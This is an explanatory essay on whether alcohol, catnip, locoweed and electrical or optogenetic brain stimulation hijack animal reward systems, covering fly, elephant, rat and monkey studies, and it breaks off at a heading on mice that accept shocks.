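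The lack of mating drove the drinking, and rejection itself mattered little. Males placed with decapitated virgin females, which could neither reject them nor mate, preferred alcohol about as much as the rejected males did. Virgin males living in groups also preferred alcohol more than mated males did. When rejected males spent two and a half hours with receptive females just before the test, their preference fell markedly.

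Shohat-Ophir and colleagues traced the effect to neuropeptide F, a signalling molecule in the fly's brain. Mated males had the most of it and rejected males the least. When the researchers reduced the number of receptors for it, mated males became keener on alcohol. When they switched on the neurons that make it, virgin males avoided alcohol. Alcohol vapour also briefly raised the production of neuropeptide F. The researchers propose that its activity represents the state of the fly's reward system, so that a male short of it seeks any reward that will make up the deficit, and alcohol can substitute for sex by triggering the system artificially.

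*Neuroecology of alcohol risk and reward* (Keesey, Doll and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. Fermenting fruit, especially citrus, contains methanol as well as ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. Male flies that touched methanol produced far more of several pheromones that attract females. Contact with alcohol, including the amounts in fermenting orange, raised these pheromones to 100 to 1,000 times their levels in males on laboratory food. When the researchers used methanol containing a heavy form of hydrogen, the heavy hydrogen turned up in the pheromones, so the flies were apparently making them partly from the methanol. Ethanol had a similar but smaller effect.

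The researchers then let two males compete for one female. When the female mated, she chose the male that had lived with fermented orange over the one kept on laboratory food 63% of the time. The orange-fed males also succeeded faster, in 517 seconds on average compared with 889. The contest doesn't isolate the effect of alcohol, because the two diets differed in other ways. But the labelled methanol, and earlier evidence that these pheromones help males win mates, make alcohol's effect on pheromones a good explanation. Unmated males were also more drawn to both alcohols than males that had just mated, which fits this explanation because unmated males have more to gain from smelling attractive.

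Methanol is also poisonous. All the flies exposed to a 3% solution survived, but those exposed to 15% all died within hours. Keesey and colleagues found three types of smell receptor that respond to alcohols. Flies lost nearly all their attraction to methanol when the researchers silenced either of the two types on the antennae. The third type, on a pair of smaller mouthpart organs called palps, drives flies away from high concentrations. When the researchers used heat to activate the cells carrying that receptor, the flies retreated even with no odor present. In *Mating experience and food deprivation modulate odor preference and dispersal*, male flies were likewise most attracted to the smell of ethanol at 2 to 4% and were repelled by higher concentrations.

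The two explanations are partly compatible. Neuropeptide F could be how a male's brain registers that he hasn't mated, and better pheromones could be why natural selection made unmated males seek alcohol. Keesey and colleagues accept the earlier findings on neuropeptide F and object mainly to the idea that flies drink to cope with rejection. The decapitated-female test supports their objection, since it showed that males didn't have to be rejected to want alcohol. A later study, *Failure to mate enhances investment in behaviors that may promote mating reward*, lends some support to the coping idea. It found that rejection seems to put males under some kind of stress, since rejected males also cope worse with starvation, an effect that again depends on the receptor for neuropeptide F.

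Flies also seek alcohol in ways that mating success doesn't explain. *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* reports that they gradually drink more, put up with bitter quinine to get alcohol, and return to heavy drinking after a period without it. They can't use its calories efficiently to survive. Keesey told the Max Planck Society that the three smell pathways let flies get the benefits of alcohol "without risking alcohol intoxication", but the flies in Shohat-Ophir's experiment willingly ate food containing 15% ethanol and probably got drunk on it. Wild flies favour fruit with less than 7% ethanol, so an attraction that benefits them there may well lead them to consume too much in the laboratory.

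Park, Tran and colleagues, in *Alcohol potentiates a pheromone signal in flies* (2020), found that male flies fought more on food with 5% ethanol, although no alcohol was detectable in their blood. The cause was the smell of ethanol rather than intoxication, as the smell made the males' antennae more sensitive to a male pheromone that provokes aggression. Males have a reason to fight over such food because females like to lay eggs in it, where alcohol suppresses microbes and competing species.

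Given the pheromone measurements, seeking alcohol probably helps a male fly reproduce in the wild. The rejected males are therefore not a clear case of hijacking, even though they preferred a toxic drug to ordinary food and the preference depended on the reward system. Nobody has compared how many offspring wild males have when they find more or less methanol, but mating success is a much closer measure of fitness than anything researchers have measured in drinking monkeys.

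### A gene for breaking down alcohol

If the ancestors of humans regularly consumed alcohol, their genes might contain evidence of it. ADH4 is an enzyme in the mouth and digestive tract that starts to break down alcohol before it reaches the rest of the body. Papers call its gene either ADH4 or ADH7. In 2015, Matthew Carrigan and colleagues compared the enzyme in 18 primate species and reconstructed nine ancestral versions of it. In most primates, ADH4 hardly acts on ethanol. But about 10 million years ago, in the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, a mutation changed one amino acid and made the enzyme 40 times as efficient at breaking ethanol down.

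The new amino acid is bulkier, so it narrows the pocket where the enzyme holds its target. Small molecules such as ethanol fit better, and larger ones fit worse. Clites, Hofmann and Pierce (2023), in *The Promise of an Evolutionary Perspective of Alcohol Consumption*, point out that the older version worked well on geraniol and similar compounds that leafy plants make to deter animals. This trade-off would make sense if these apes were eating more fermented fruit. Carrigan and colleagues suggest that the apes had begun to spend more time on the ground, where fallen fruit ferments. Aye-ayes have the same mutation, although their lineage separated from the apes' long before it arose in apes. Aye-ayes spend up to 20% of their feeding time in the wet season on the nectar of the traveller's tree, which may ferment, but the researchers who tested the aye-ayes' preferences had no measurements of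 the nectar's alcohol content.

*Diet and the evolution of ADH7 across seven orders of mammals* (Pinto, Janiak and colleagues, 2023) compared 171 species and found little statistical evidence that diet explains which mammals have kept a working ADH7 gene or which have changed its crucial amino acid. An earlier study of 79 species by Mareike Janiak and colleagues had seemed to extend the apparent link with diet, because the gene had stopped working in several lineages whose diets probably contain little alcohol, such as whales. The 2023 study included many more fruit and nectar eaters. Baboons, macaques and vervets lack the amino acid change but are still attracted to alcohol, and some vervets drink very large amounts.

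The ADH4 mutation is decent evidence that alcohol mattered to these apes, and it fits Dudley's hypothesis. But even if fermented fruit did favour the mutation, that doesn't show that the apes sought alcohol out. An ape that ate fermented fruit only because it was hungry would benefit just as much from clearing the alcohol quickly.

More recent human gene variants may help show whether drinking reduced fitness. Some people carry variants that speed up the first step in breaking down alcohol or slow down the second, so a toxic intermediate called acetaldehyde builds up. It causes flushing, a racing heart and nausea, which puts people off drinking. Clites and colleagues describe one fast variant, of the gene ADH1B, that ranges in frequency from 98.5% in south-east China to 2% in the south-west. The pattern resembles the spread of early farming and brewing, and ancient DNA suggests that the variant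 became more common in northern China over the past 4,000 years. If drinking was the cause, people who disliked alcohol left more descendants than others, as we would expect if alcohol had been hijacking human reward circuits and reducing fitness. But Clites and colleagues note that the variant could also have spread because it protected against infection or against toxins from mouldy rice.

### Can marula fruit make elephants drunk?

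The dispute over whether marula fruit intoxicates elephants also depends on how animals break down alcohol. In about 1839, Zulu guides told the French naturalist Adulphe Delegorgue that bull elephants became strangely aggressive after eating the fruit. Delegorgue wrote that elephants share the human fondness for "a gentle warming of the brain", and the safari industry has continued to tell the story. In *Myth, Marula, and Elephant*, Morris, Humphreys and Reynolds (2006) tried to settle the dispute by calculation.

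They began with a 70 kg person, who needs about 90 ml of pure alcohol to reach 150 mg per 100 ml of blood and be plainly drunk. That person has about 4.9 kg of blood, and a 3,000 kg elephant has about 105 kg. An elephant eats at least 1% of its weight a day, so they assumed 30 kg of marula, or 714 fruits. They also accepted, for the sake of argument, a claim that the fruit can reach 7% alcohol:

- 90 ml × (105 ÷ 4.9) ≈ 1.9 litres of pure alcohol
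- 1.9 litres ÷ 0.07 ≈ 27 litres of liquid at 7%
- 27 litres ÷ 714 fruits ≈ 38 ml per fruit

According to the University of Bristol's *Drunken elephants and the marula fruit myth*, an elephant would have to eat more than 1,400 well-fermented marulas at once to get drunk. The average marula has a volume of only about 22 ml, including the stone.

Morris and colleagues also tried scaling by body size. In direct proportion to weight, the elephant would need about 55 litres at 7% alcohol. But large animals have slower metabolisms for their weight, so ignoring metabolism when scaling doses can be dangerous. In 1962 researchers killed an elephant with 297 mg of LSD, when scaling from humans by metabolic rate would have given less than 4 mg. Morris and colleagues adjust for metabolism and reduce their estimate to about 10 litres. The metabolic scaling exponent they cite, 0.738, gives about 21 litres,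 so the lower figure is hard to reproduce.

In their second model, an elephant walking an average distance through typical marula woodland might pass 131 fruiting trees in a day and have access to 48 kg of ripe fruit. If marula made up half its diet and contained 3% alcohol, about the strength of weak marula beer, the elephant would take in 0.3 g of alcohol per kg of body weight. Morris and colleagues consider this about half of what it would need to get drunk. They conclude that drunken elephants are very unlikely, and suggest that any odd behaviour might come from another poison, such as the toxic beetle pupae that live in marula bark.

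The 27-litre figure assumes that elephants become drunk at the human level of 150 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood, but in an experiment they cite, captive elephants became drunk at 50 to 100 mg. At 50 mg, the elephant would need only 9 litres at 7% alcohol, or about 13 ml per fruit, which would fit inside a marula.

In *Genetic evidence of widespread variation in ethanol metabolism among mammals* (2020), Janiak and colleagues objected to comparing elephants with humans. African elephants are among the mammals whose ADH4 gene no longer works, while humans have an unusually efficient version. The University of Calgary (2020), where Janiak worked, calls it a "fatal flaw" to assume that elephants break down alcohol as fast as people do. If elephants break it down more slowly, a smaller amount might make them drunk, and its effects might last longer.

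The reply is right about the method, but it doesn't make it likely that elephants get drunk. ADH4 is only one of several enzymes that break down alcohol, and nobody has measured how quickly elephants clear it. Morris and colleagues had already considered whether elephants might be unusually slow to do so, and argued that this would contradict the doses captive elephants needed to get drunk.

A bigger problem for the story is that the fruit probably contains too little alcohol. Only one author seems to have reported 7% alcohol in marula. Measurements of 18 other kinds of fruit ranged from 0.04 to 0.72%, though overripe palm fruit can be much stronger. Elephants also pick marulas from the branch, before the fruit has had much time to ferment. At 0.7%, 30 kg of fruit would contain about 210 g of alcohol, or 0.07 g per kg of the elephant's body weight, equivalent to about half a standard drink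 for a person. Even if an elephant broke down none of the alcohol, it would have to keep eating for a week or so to approach the doses in dispute.

Elephants like alcohol. According to Save the Elephants' *Elephants Really Can’t Hold Their Liquor*, a herd of 150 broke into a brewery in West Bengal in 1974, got drunk and killed five people. Maro and colleagues note that captive elephants in South Africa can also pick out the more sugary marulas by the smell of ethanol and a related compound. Clites and colleagues report that ethanol in the scent accounted for nearly half of the variation in the elephants' fruit preferences. These findings are the best evidence from any large mammal for the first part of Dudley's hypothesis, that alcohol guides animals to sugary food.

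### Catnip and locoweed

Popular stories about animals and other drugs often have little evidence behind them. The story that dolphins get high on pufferfish comes mainly from film footage, without any measurement of the toxin in the dolphins or its effect on them. The evidence is much better for catnip and for silver vine, an Asian plant with a similar effect.

Many cats rub their faces on catnip and silver vine and roll in them, apparently in bliss. In *The characteristic response of domestic cats to plant iridoids allows them to gain chemical defense against mosquitoes* (2021), Uenoyama and colleagues showed that nepetalactol, a compound from silver vine, is enough to cause this response. Cats had more beta-endorphin, one of the body's own opioids, in their blood after responding to nepetalactol, and a drug that blocks opioid receptors suppressed the rubbing. Silver vine therefore seems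 to activate the cat's reward circuit chemically, with no food or mate involved.

But rubbing against silver vine also transfers nepetalactol to the cat's fur, where it repels mosquitoes. In the researchers' tests, about half as many mosquitoes landed on cats with the compound on their heads as on untreated cats. Mosquitoes carry disease, so the response may well have evolved because it protects cats, much as the attraction to methanol may have evolved because it helps flies to mate. The experiments didn't establish how much the protection matters to a wild cat's survival. Still, a few minutes of rolling in silver vine gives a cat some protection from mosquitoes, a benefit that researchers couldn't have found by studying the opioid response alone.

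Locoweed clearly harms livestock, but it is doubtful that they find it rewarding. Locoweeds are plants of the western United States, related to peas, that contain the toxin swainsonine. Livestock that eat them for weeks lose weight, miscarry, develop nerve damage and may die. Ranchers have long said that the animals become addicted. Ralphs, Panter and James (1991) tested this with sheep that already had chronic locoweed poisoning, and gave their conclusion in the title, *Grazing behavior and forage preference of sheep with chronic locoweed toxicosis suggest no addiction*. Livestock have more ordinary reasons to eat locoweed, since it is often green when the surrounding grass is dry or dormant, and animals copy others already eating it. Like the waxwings with their old crab apples, they seem to be eating what is available, and the poison takes effect too slowly for them to learn to avoid it.

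## Electrical self-stimulation in rats and monkeys

Fermenting fruit can provide calories and silver vine can repel insects, even if both also activate an animal's reward circuit. An electric current in the brain does neither, so an animal that works for it is clearly bypassing whatever its reward circuit evolved to secure. The harder question is whether animals will give up food and water for the current even when they badly need them.

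### A misplaced electrode

James Olds had trained as a psychologist and knew little about brain surgery when he joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in 1953. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), a graduate student named Peter Milner taught him to implant electrodes. Olds aimed at a part of the midbrain involved in sleep and waking, but the electrode ended up much further forward. Nobody knows exactly where it was, because Olds and Milner had only an X-ray. The rat died before they had finished testing it, and they could not recover its brain.

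While checking the equipment one Sunday morning, Olds put the rat in an open enclosure and now and then pressed a hand-held button that sent current into its brain for a quarter of a second, as Thompson (1999) recounts in *James Olds*. The rat kept returning to the place where it had last received the current. Olds later found that he could draw it to a different corner within five minutes by stimulating it for every step in the right direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms, where it received the current halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there without going on to the food.

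Other researchers had already stimulated the same parts of the brain without making this discovery. Norgren points out that in the 1930s Erna and Frederic Gibbs stimulated more than 400 sites in the brains of cats and found three that made the cats purr. All three were in the part of the hypothalamus where Olds later found that rats stimulate themselves fastest. But the Gibbses were studying convulsions, and they never gave the cats a way to trigger the stimulation themselves.

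The laboratory had no lever box, so Milner built one. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported results from a larger group of rats. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, every lever press sent current into the rat's brain for three hours, and pressing did nothing for another half-hour. The comparison was necessary because a rat in a small box with a large lever will often press it by accident. Olds and Milner concluded that the current was rewarding if the rat pressed more when the lever worked, and unpleasant if it pressed less.

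### Where the current works

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes the method that he settled on:

1. The experimenter lowers a pair of silver wires, each about a quarter of a millimetre thick, through a hole in the rat's skull and screws their plastic holder to the bone. Insulation covers the wires except at the tips.
2. A loose lead connects the holder to an electrical stimulator, so the rat can move freely around a small box with a pedal in it.
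3. When the rat steps on the pedal, it closes the circuit and sends an alternating current of 5 to 100 microamperes into its brain.
4. The current stops when the rat lets go, or after half a second if it doesn't. To get more, the rat has to release the pedal and press again.
5. After the experiments, the experimenter slices and stains the brain to find out where the tips were.

Rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour even when it did nothing, because it lay under the only opening they could look out of. After that they pressed it no more than about five times an hour. When the current was rewarding, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. When it was unpleasant, they pressed two or three times and then left the pedal alone for the rest of the test.

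In an early experiment, Olds tried to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random with 76 electrodes. Rats sought stimulation at 36 of the sites, avoided it at 11, and were indifferent to it at the other 29. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, a later article for Caltech's magazine, Olds gave lower figures, with a quarter to a third of sites rewarding and about one in twelve unpleasant. By either count, stimulation can bypass natural rewards in a large part of a rat's brain. This surprised psychologists at the time, many of whom thought that a reward was only the relief of some discomfort such as hunger. If that were true, stimulating a comfortable rat should not have rewarded it.

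The rate of pressing depended heavily on where the electrode was. At one site in the midbrain, rats pressed up to 7,000 times an hour, or nearly twice a second. Rates of about 5,000 were common at the back of the hypothalamus, while rates at the front ranged from 400 to 1,100. Further forward in the brain, they ranged from 200 to about 3,000. Thompson reports that Olds's later mapping found that the most reliable region was the lateral hypothalamus and the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that passes through it.

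At some sites, the appeal of the current also depended on what the rat needed. With electrodes in a certain part of the hypothalamus, hungry rats pressed faster than full ones, and at one setting a hungry rat made three times as many responses. Sex hormones mattered at other sites. Olds castrated a rat with an electrode in a forebrain structure called the caudate nucleus and then gave it testosterone. The rat worked for a current of 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high, but would not work even for 55 when its testosterone was low. Across 16 rats, the sites where hunger increased pressing tended to be those where testosterone reduced it, and vice versa. An electrode may partly activate a system for food or a system for sex; it doesn't seem to switch on a single, all-purpose reward.

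### How hard rats will work

To answer psychologists who doubted that the current was a reward, Olds had hungry rats run a maze, some for food and others for current. The psychologists had suggested that the current might only excite the rat, which then hit a large pedal by accident, or that each pulse might leave something like an itch that the next pulse relieved. By the end, the rats running for current were as fast as those running for food. The current group's first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. These rats had received no current since the day before, so on that first run they could not have been trying to relieve the after-effects of the last pulse.

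To measure how much the rats wanted the current, Olds gave them three pulses at one end of a box and made them cross an electrified grid to get three more at the other end. He increased the shock to their feet until they would no longer cross. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated for food. Olds wrote in 1958 that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as the hunger. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* puts the difference at four times as much shock. It also mentions rats that pressed one pedal as many as 100 times to get access to a second pedal that delivered the current.

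Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed a pedal for stimulation for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Not every rewarding site had this effect. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, in the forebrain, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or 24, so it was evidently sated. Olds's results from forebrain sites alone would not have suggested that animals can't stop pursuing brain stimulation.

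Rats will work very hard for stimulation they expect to get, but they can also stop abruptly when the current is switched off. One of the first rats that Olds tested with a lever pressed it about every five seconds for half an hour. When he switched off the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One free pulse was enough to start it pressing again. *On the neural computation of utility* describes a rat that hurries to a goal box as long as it expects stimulation there, but lies down and yawns once it stops expecting it.

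Fast pressing doesn't prove that the rat enjoys the current. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* describes sites, first studied by the psychologist Warren Roberts, where an animal will press very rapidly if it has to stay in the box but will leave if it finds a way out. Olds thought the current was exciting opposing groups of neurons that would not normally be active together.

### Giving up food and water

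Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave 14 rats access to food for only one hour a day. During that hour, the rats could press one bar for food or another for brain stimulation, so choosing stimulation could leave them underfed. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area all kept up their weight. The other ten had electrodes aimed at the medial forebrain bundle in the hypothalamus. Four of these also kept up their weight, but six spent most of the hour stimulating themselves and virtually ignored the food.

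Olds, who had taught Routtenberg, later described what may be the same experiment, though he gave the feeding time as 45 minutes. He wrote that the rats would have died of starvation "but for the benign intervention of the experimenter".

The six self-starving rats meet all three tests for hijacking. The current produced reward without its usual benefits, it displaced the only food the rats could get all day, and starvation is a very clear fitness cost. This evidence is much stronger than any from animals that eat fermented fruit, and stronger than that from the heavy-drinking vervets, whose survival nobody measured. However, the experimenters designed the environment to produce this fitness cost, which greatly affects how far the result generalises.

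In an experiment reported in the same issue of the journal, G. Spies gave hungry rats separate choices between food and stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred stimulation even after going without food for a long time, while rats with electrodes at other rewarding sites did not. Since the rats made one choice at a time, the preference can't be explained by their being too busy pressing to notice anything else.

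Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, asked whether rats that neglect food will also neglect water. They deprived 16 rats of water for 23½ hours a day. In daily half-hour sessions, the rats first learned to press a lever for 0.1 ml of water per press. Then, for four days, they could also press a lever on the opposite wall for 0.3 seconds of brain stimulation. After two weeks of unlimited food and water, the rats went through the same procedure with food pellets in place of water. Rossi and Stutz classed a rat as depriving itself if its pressing for food or water stayed below half its earlier rate on all four days and did not recover.

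The eight rats that deprived themselves of water also deprived themselves of food. If the two kinds of neglect had been unrelated, the chance of this complete overlap would have been about 1 in 13,000. These rats ignored food and water almost completely during the competition, while the other eight kept pressing for both at a stable rate. Seven of the self-depriving rats had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that contains many dopamine cells. None of the other eight had an electrode in the bundle.

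About half the rats neglected food in Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment, and exactly half did in Rossi and Stutz's. These proportions are weak evidence about rats in general, because they depend on where the experimenters put the electrodes. But the experiments do show that rats of the same kind, on the same schedule, behave very differently depending on which fibres the current reaches. Even among Routtenberg and Lindy's rats with hypothalamic electrodes, the six that starved themselves had electrodes extensively in the medial forebrain bundle, while the four that kept up their weight had electrodes further to the side.

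### False fullness or a stronger reward

A starving rat might ignore food because it no longer feels hungry. Spies suggested that stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, which researchers then regarded as a feeding centre, activates the cells that normally signal that an animal has eaten. The current would then "short circuit" the mechanism that reduces hunger. Routtenberg and Lindy proposed that stimulation changes body temperature and blood glucose and makes the rat more active, all of which can reduce eating.

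Alternatively, the rat may be as hungry as ever but want the current more. This is closer to what people usually mean by hijacking, because the rat gives up food it still wants. If the current instead made the rat feel full, ignoring food would be a sensible response to a false signal about its body.

In 1971, Stutz, Rossi and their colleague Bowring had found a way to separate these explanations, which Rossi and Stutz used again in 1978. While each rat was choosing between the two levers, they recorded the timing of its brain stimulation on magnetic tape. Later they disconnected the stimulation lever, leaving only the food or water lever working, and played the tape back so that the rat received the same pulses in the same pattern without pressing. If the current made the rat feel full, it should have kept neglecting its food. If the rat had merely preferred the current, it should have gone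 back to eating, since it was now getting the current anyway.

The rats went back to eating and drinking. The replayed stimulation did not significantly reduce pressing for food or water, even in the rats that had almost entirely ignored both. These rats pressed more for food during the replay than in the recovery period just before it, though no more than before the competition began. Rossi and Stutz thought these rats might have needed longer to recover because they had lost more weight.

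The test is convincing evidence against a false signal of fullness, because the replayed pulses should have produced any such signal too. It is weaker evidence against the effects of exertion, since a rat that has to press thousands of times gets more exercise than one that receives the current without pressing. It also doesn't establish why the current was so attractive. The self-depriving rats had pressed faster for stimulation than the others even before another reward competed with it, which fits the idea that the current was a stronger reward for them. But their electrodes were also in different places, and Rossi and Stutz acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of reward strength from that of electrode location. To do that, they would have needed a site outside the bundle that rats stimulated just as fast, and nobody had reported one.

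Some other evidence counts against false fullness. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every rat that ate when its hypothalamus was stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate. It would be odd for a signal of fullness to make a rat eat. Going without food also often made these rats press much faster. In Rossi and Stutz's rats, however, 30-second bursts of stimulation produced no eating, drinking or gnawing, so stimulation can be rewarding without provoking an appetite.

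The best evidence that stimulation reduces hunger comes from dogs. Sadowski describes dogs that rejected attractive food while stimulating certain parts of their forebrains, which was originally interpreted as a sign that the current made them feel briefly but strongly full. A dog absorbed in something better might also reject food, so the finding is hard to interpret without a replay test. The sites were also in the forebrain, where stimulation did not lead rats in Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment to starve themselves. Stimulation could well reduce hunger at some sites and be more appealing than food at others.

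Surgeons have tried to relieve severe depression by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, and this work led to a much longer test of unearned stimulation. To find out whether the treatment was safe, Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, stimulated the bundle on both sides of the brain in 12 rats continuously for three to six weeks, with food always in the cage. The rats ate about a quarter less than usual for up to 20 days and lost 4 to 6% of their weight, then regained it with the current still on. They were also much more active at first, which may explain some of the weight loss.

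Furlanetti and colleagues say that their results "unambiguously refute" the idea that the rewarding effect of such stimulation outweighs the need to eat. This claim is too strong, as they partly recognise when they list the differences from the earlier work. Their rats had no lever and nothing to gain by ignoring the food. They showed that the current by itself does little lasting damage to appetite. The experiment is therefore closer to Rossi and Stutz's replay test than to a refutation of self-starvation, and it supports the view that rats starve because they have to choose between food and stimulation.

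### Do rats really press until they die?

Experiments support the claim that some rats, with electrodes in the right place, will ignore food to a dangerous degree if they can get it only while the current is available. This is narrower than the popular belief, discussed in a Skeptics Stack Exchange thread, that rats will press a lever until they starve.

Routtenberg and Lindy's rats starved largely because of their feeding schedule. A rat normally eats many small meals throughout the day, so spending an hour pressing a lever would do it little harm if it could eat during the other 23. These rats could eat only during the hour when the lever was available, so preferring the lever for that hour was enough to starve them. Furlanetti and colleagues cite experiments from 1967 and 1968 in which Routtenberg found that rats on restricted feeding starved themselves even without an electrode if they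 had an activity wheel to run in. If a wheel can have this effect, self-starvation is weak evidence that electrical stimulation has a unique power over animals, although it remains good evidence that stimulation can displace food.

In 1964, Valenstein and Beer described a rat that pressed a lever for stimulation over a period of 20 days. This is evidence against the popular story that rats will press until they die. A rat without water dies long before 20 days, so this one must have stopped to drink, and almost certainly to eat as well. An animal can evidently survive long-term self-stimulation, provided it doesn't have to choose between the lever and its only meal.

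Whether animals choose stimulation also depends on the alternative. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) gave five rats up to 100 choices a session between one or two sugar pellets and half a second of current to the medial forebrain bundle, where one would expect rats to prefer stimulation. The researchers kept the rats at about 90% of their normal weight and varied the pulse frequency from the lowest that a rat would work for to one that produced almost its fastest pressing. The rats either preferred sugar or had no clear preference, depending on the frequency and the number of pellets.

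Several differences may explain why this result seems to contradict the older experiments. McMurray and colleagues made the rats wait five seconds after each choice, so they could not get the thousands of pulses an hour that Olds's rats did. That can't be the whole explanation, because Spies's rats also made separate choices, and those with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred the current. The strength of the stimulation may matter more. McMurray and colleagues used the lowest current that kept each rat pressing at a good rate, whereas Rossi and Stutz adjusted theirs to produce the fastest pressing possible without convulsions or disruptive movements. Sugar is also an especially attractive food. With only five rats, the experiment may have been too small to detect a preference, but it does show that an electrode in the bundle is not enough to make food unimportant.

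Thirteen other rats in the same study chose between two strengths of stimulation or between two numbers of pellets. They distinguished between the strengths of stimulation more reliably than between the numbers of pellets, and they took part in more trials when working for stimulation. Sugar loses some of its appeal as a rat fills up, while stimulation seems to lose less. Stimulation may therefore gain its advantage over a long session, even if a hungry rat would choose a sugar pellet first.

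Rats don't always choose the strongest current available. In an experiment by Stein and Ray (1959), two levers delivered identical bursts of pulses, but pressing one also raised the current slightly for the next press, while pressing the other lowered it. Two rats switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within fairly narrow limits for four to six hours. If they had been trying to get as much reward signal as possible, they should have kept raising the current. But a stronger current also spreads further from the electrode, and Olds found sites in the hypothalamus where raising it made rats press less, apparently because it reached neighbouring areas where stimulation is unpleasant. The two rats may have been satisfied with a moderate reward, or they may have been avoiding the side effects of a stronger current.

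### Monkeys and people

Monkeys will also work for brain stimulation, as Bursten and Delgado showed in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (1958), but monkeys given a choice have preferred food. A lack of suitable brain sites doesn't explain this preference. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a review from the University of Michigan, reports that stimulation along the medial forebrain bundle was intensely rewarding in monkeys, as it was in rats and cats, while sites nearer the olfactory parts of the cortex were rewarding to varying degrees. The review also estimates that rewarding sites take up nearly a third of a rat's brain, but a smaller share of the brain in more complex mammals.

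Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found that some neurons in the lateral hypothalamus and a neighbouring region responded to the sight or taste of food when a monkey was hungry, but not when it was full. Monkeys would electrically stimulate the area around these neurons, and did so less after eating their fill. The current at such sites probably attracts monkeys in part because it excites cells that would otherwise respond to food.

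If so, satiety still restrains the reward circuit even when an electrode is driving it, and a well-fed monkey loses some interest in the current, as it would in food. This restraint is weakest when the animal most needs it, because hunger makes the current more attractive and neglecting food more dangerous. That may be one reason Routtenberg and Lindy's hungry rats did so badly.

Surgeons have also placed electrodes in the brains of patients with severe mental illness, intractable pain or Parkinson's disease. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, electrodes thought to be in the medial forebrain bundle produced "extreme euphoria", while others relieved pain or gave a sense of well-being. Several patients with electrodes in the front of the brain said they wanted to marry the investigator. The review notes that few such reports existed, and Olds considered them often confused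 but consistently positive. The reports suggest that people find at least some of the stimulation pleasant as well as wanting it, but they came from very ill patients, whose doctors did not try to test whether they would give up food for the stimulation.

### From the electrode to dopamine cells

The electrode excites fibres that are close to its tip and fire easily. In the rat, the medial forebrain bundle contains at least 50 components, including the outgoing fibres of dopamine cells. But the dopamine fibres are thin and lack myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up a nerve fibre's signals, and it takes a strong current to make them fire. Pallikaras and Shizgal argue that the current mainly excites other, myelinated fibres.

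For decades the leading explanation was that these fibres connect to the dopamine cells, either directly or through other neurons. Pallikaras and Shizgal call this the series-circuit hypothesis. The current would excite the myelinated fibres, which would excite the dopamine cells, and the dopamine would make the rat want to press again. On the prediction-error account, the dopamine would act as a signal that something better than expected had just happened. The hypothesis fits well with the finding that drugs affecting dopamine alter self-stimulation. Furlanetti and colleagues also cite evidence that stimulating the bundle makes midbrain cells fire more by exciting fibres that run down to them.

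A more recent experiment has cast doubt on this explanation. Rats worked either for electrical stimulation of the bundle or for light that activated their dopamine cells directly, while the researchers varied the strength of the reward and how much work it required. They also gave the rats a drug that keeps dopamine active for longer by blocking its reabsorption. If the current were rewarding only because it excites dopamine cells, the drug should have changed how hard the rats worked for current and for light in the same way. It made them work harder for both, but the pattern of the increase differed between the two.

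This result led Pallikaras and Shizgal to favour a model in which signals from the two kinds of fibre join only where the brain decides what is worth pursuing. In this model, the current may still excite dopamine cells, but it can also motivate the rat without acting through them.

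## Light-driven dopamine stimulation in mice and flies

Decades of electrode experiments never settled whether activating dopamine cells alone is enough to make an animal press a lever, because electrodes excite many kinds of fibre at once. Even in the ventral tegmental area, a current also reaches other kinds of neuron and releases a mixture of chemicals in many parts of the brain, as Song, Soler-Cedeño and Xi (2024) note in *Optical Intracranial Self-Stimulation (oICSS)*.

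Optogenetics uses light instead. Researchers give chosen neurons the gene for a protein that makes them fire when light falls on them. In mice, a virus usually carries the gene into the midbrain, a genetic switch lets only the dopamine cells use it, and an optical fibre delivers the light. In flies, researchers breed animals that carry the gene, and red light reaches the brain from outside the body. The light also falls on neighbouring cells, but they don't respond. *Light, heat, action* describes an early experiment in which light triggered the neurons that launch a fly into the air, even in flies without heads.

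Researchers reported in 2011 that rodents will work for light that activates only their dopamine cells. Activating these cells is therefore enough to reward the animal, although Pallikaras and Shizgal may still be right that an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle also produces reward by another route. Mice will also work for light that activates certain cells that release glutamate or serotonin.

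Much of the behaviour resembles that of Olds's rats. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that mice pressing for light did not slow down over time the way they do when they fill up on food. But Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014) report in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* that mice quickly press less when the light stops coming.

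### Mice that accept shocks

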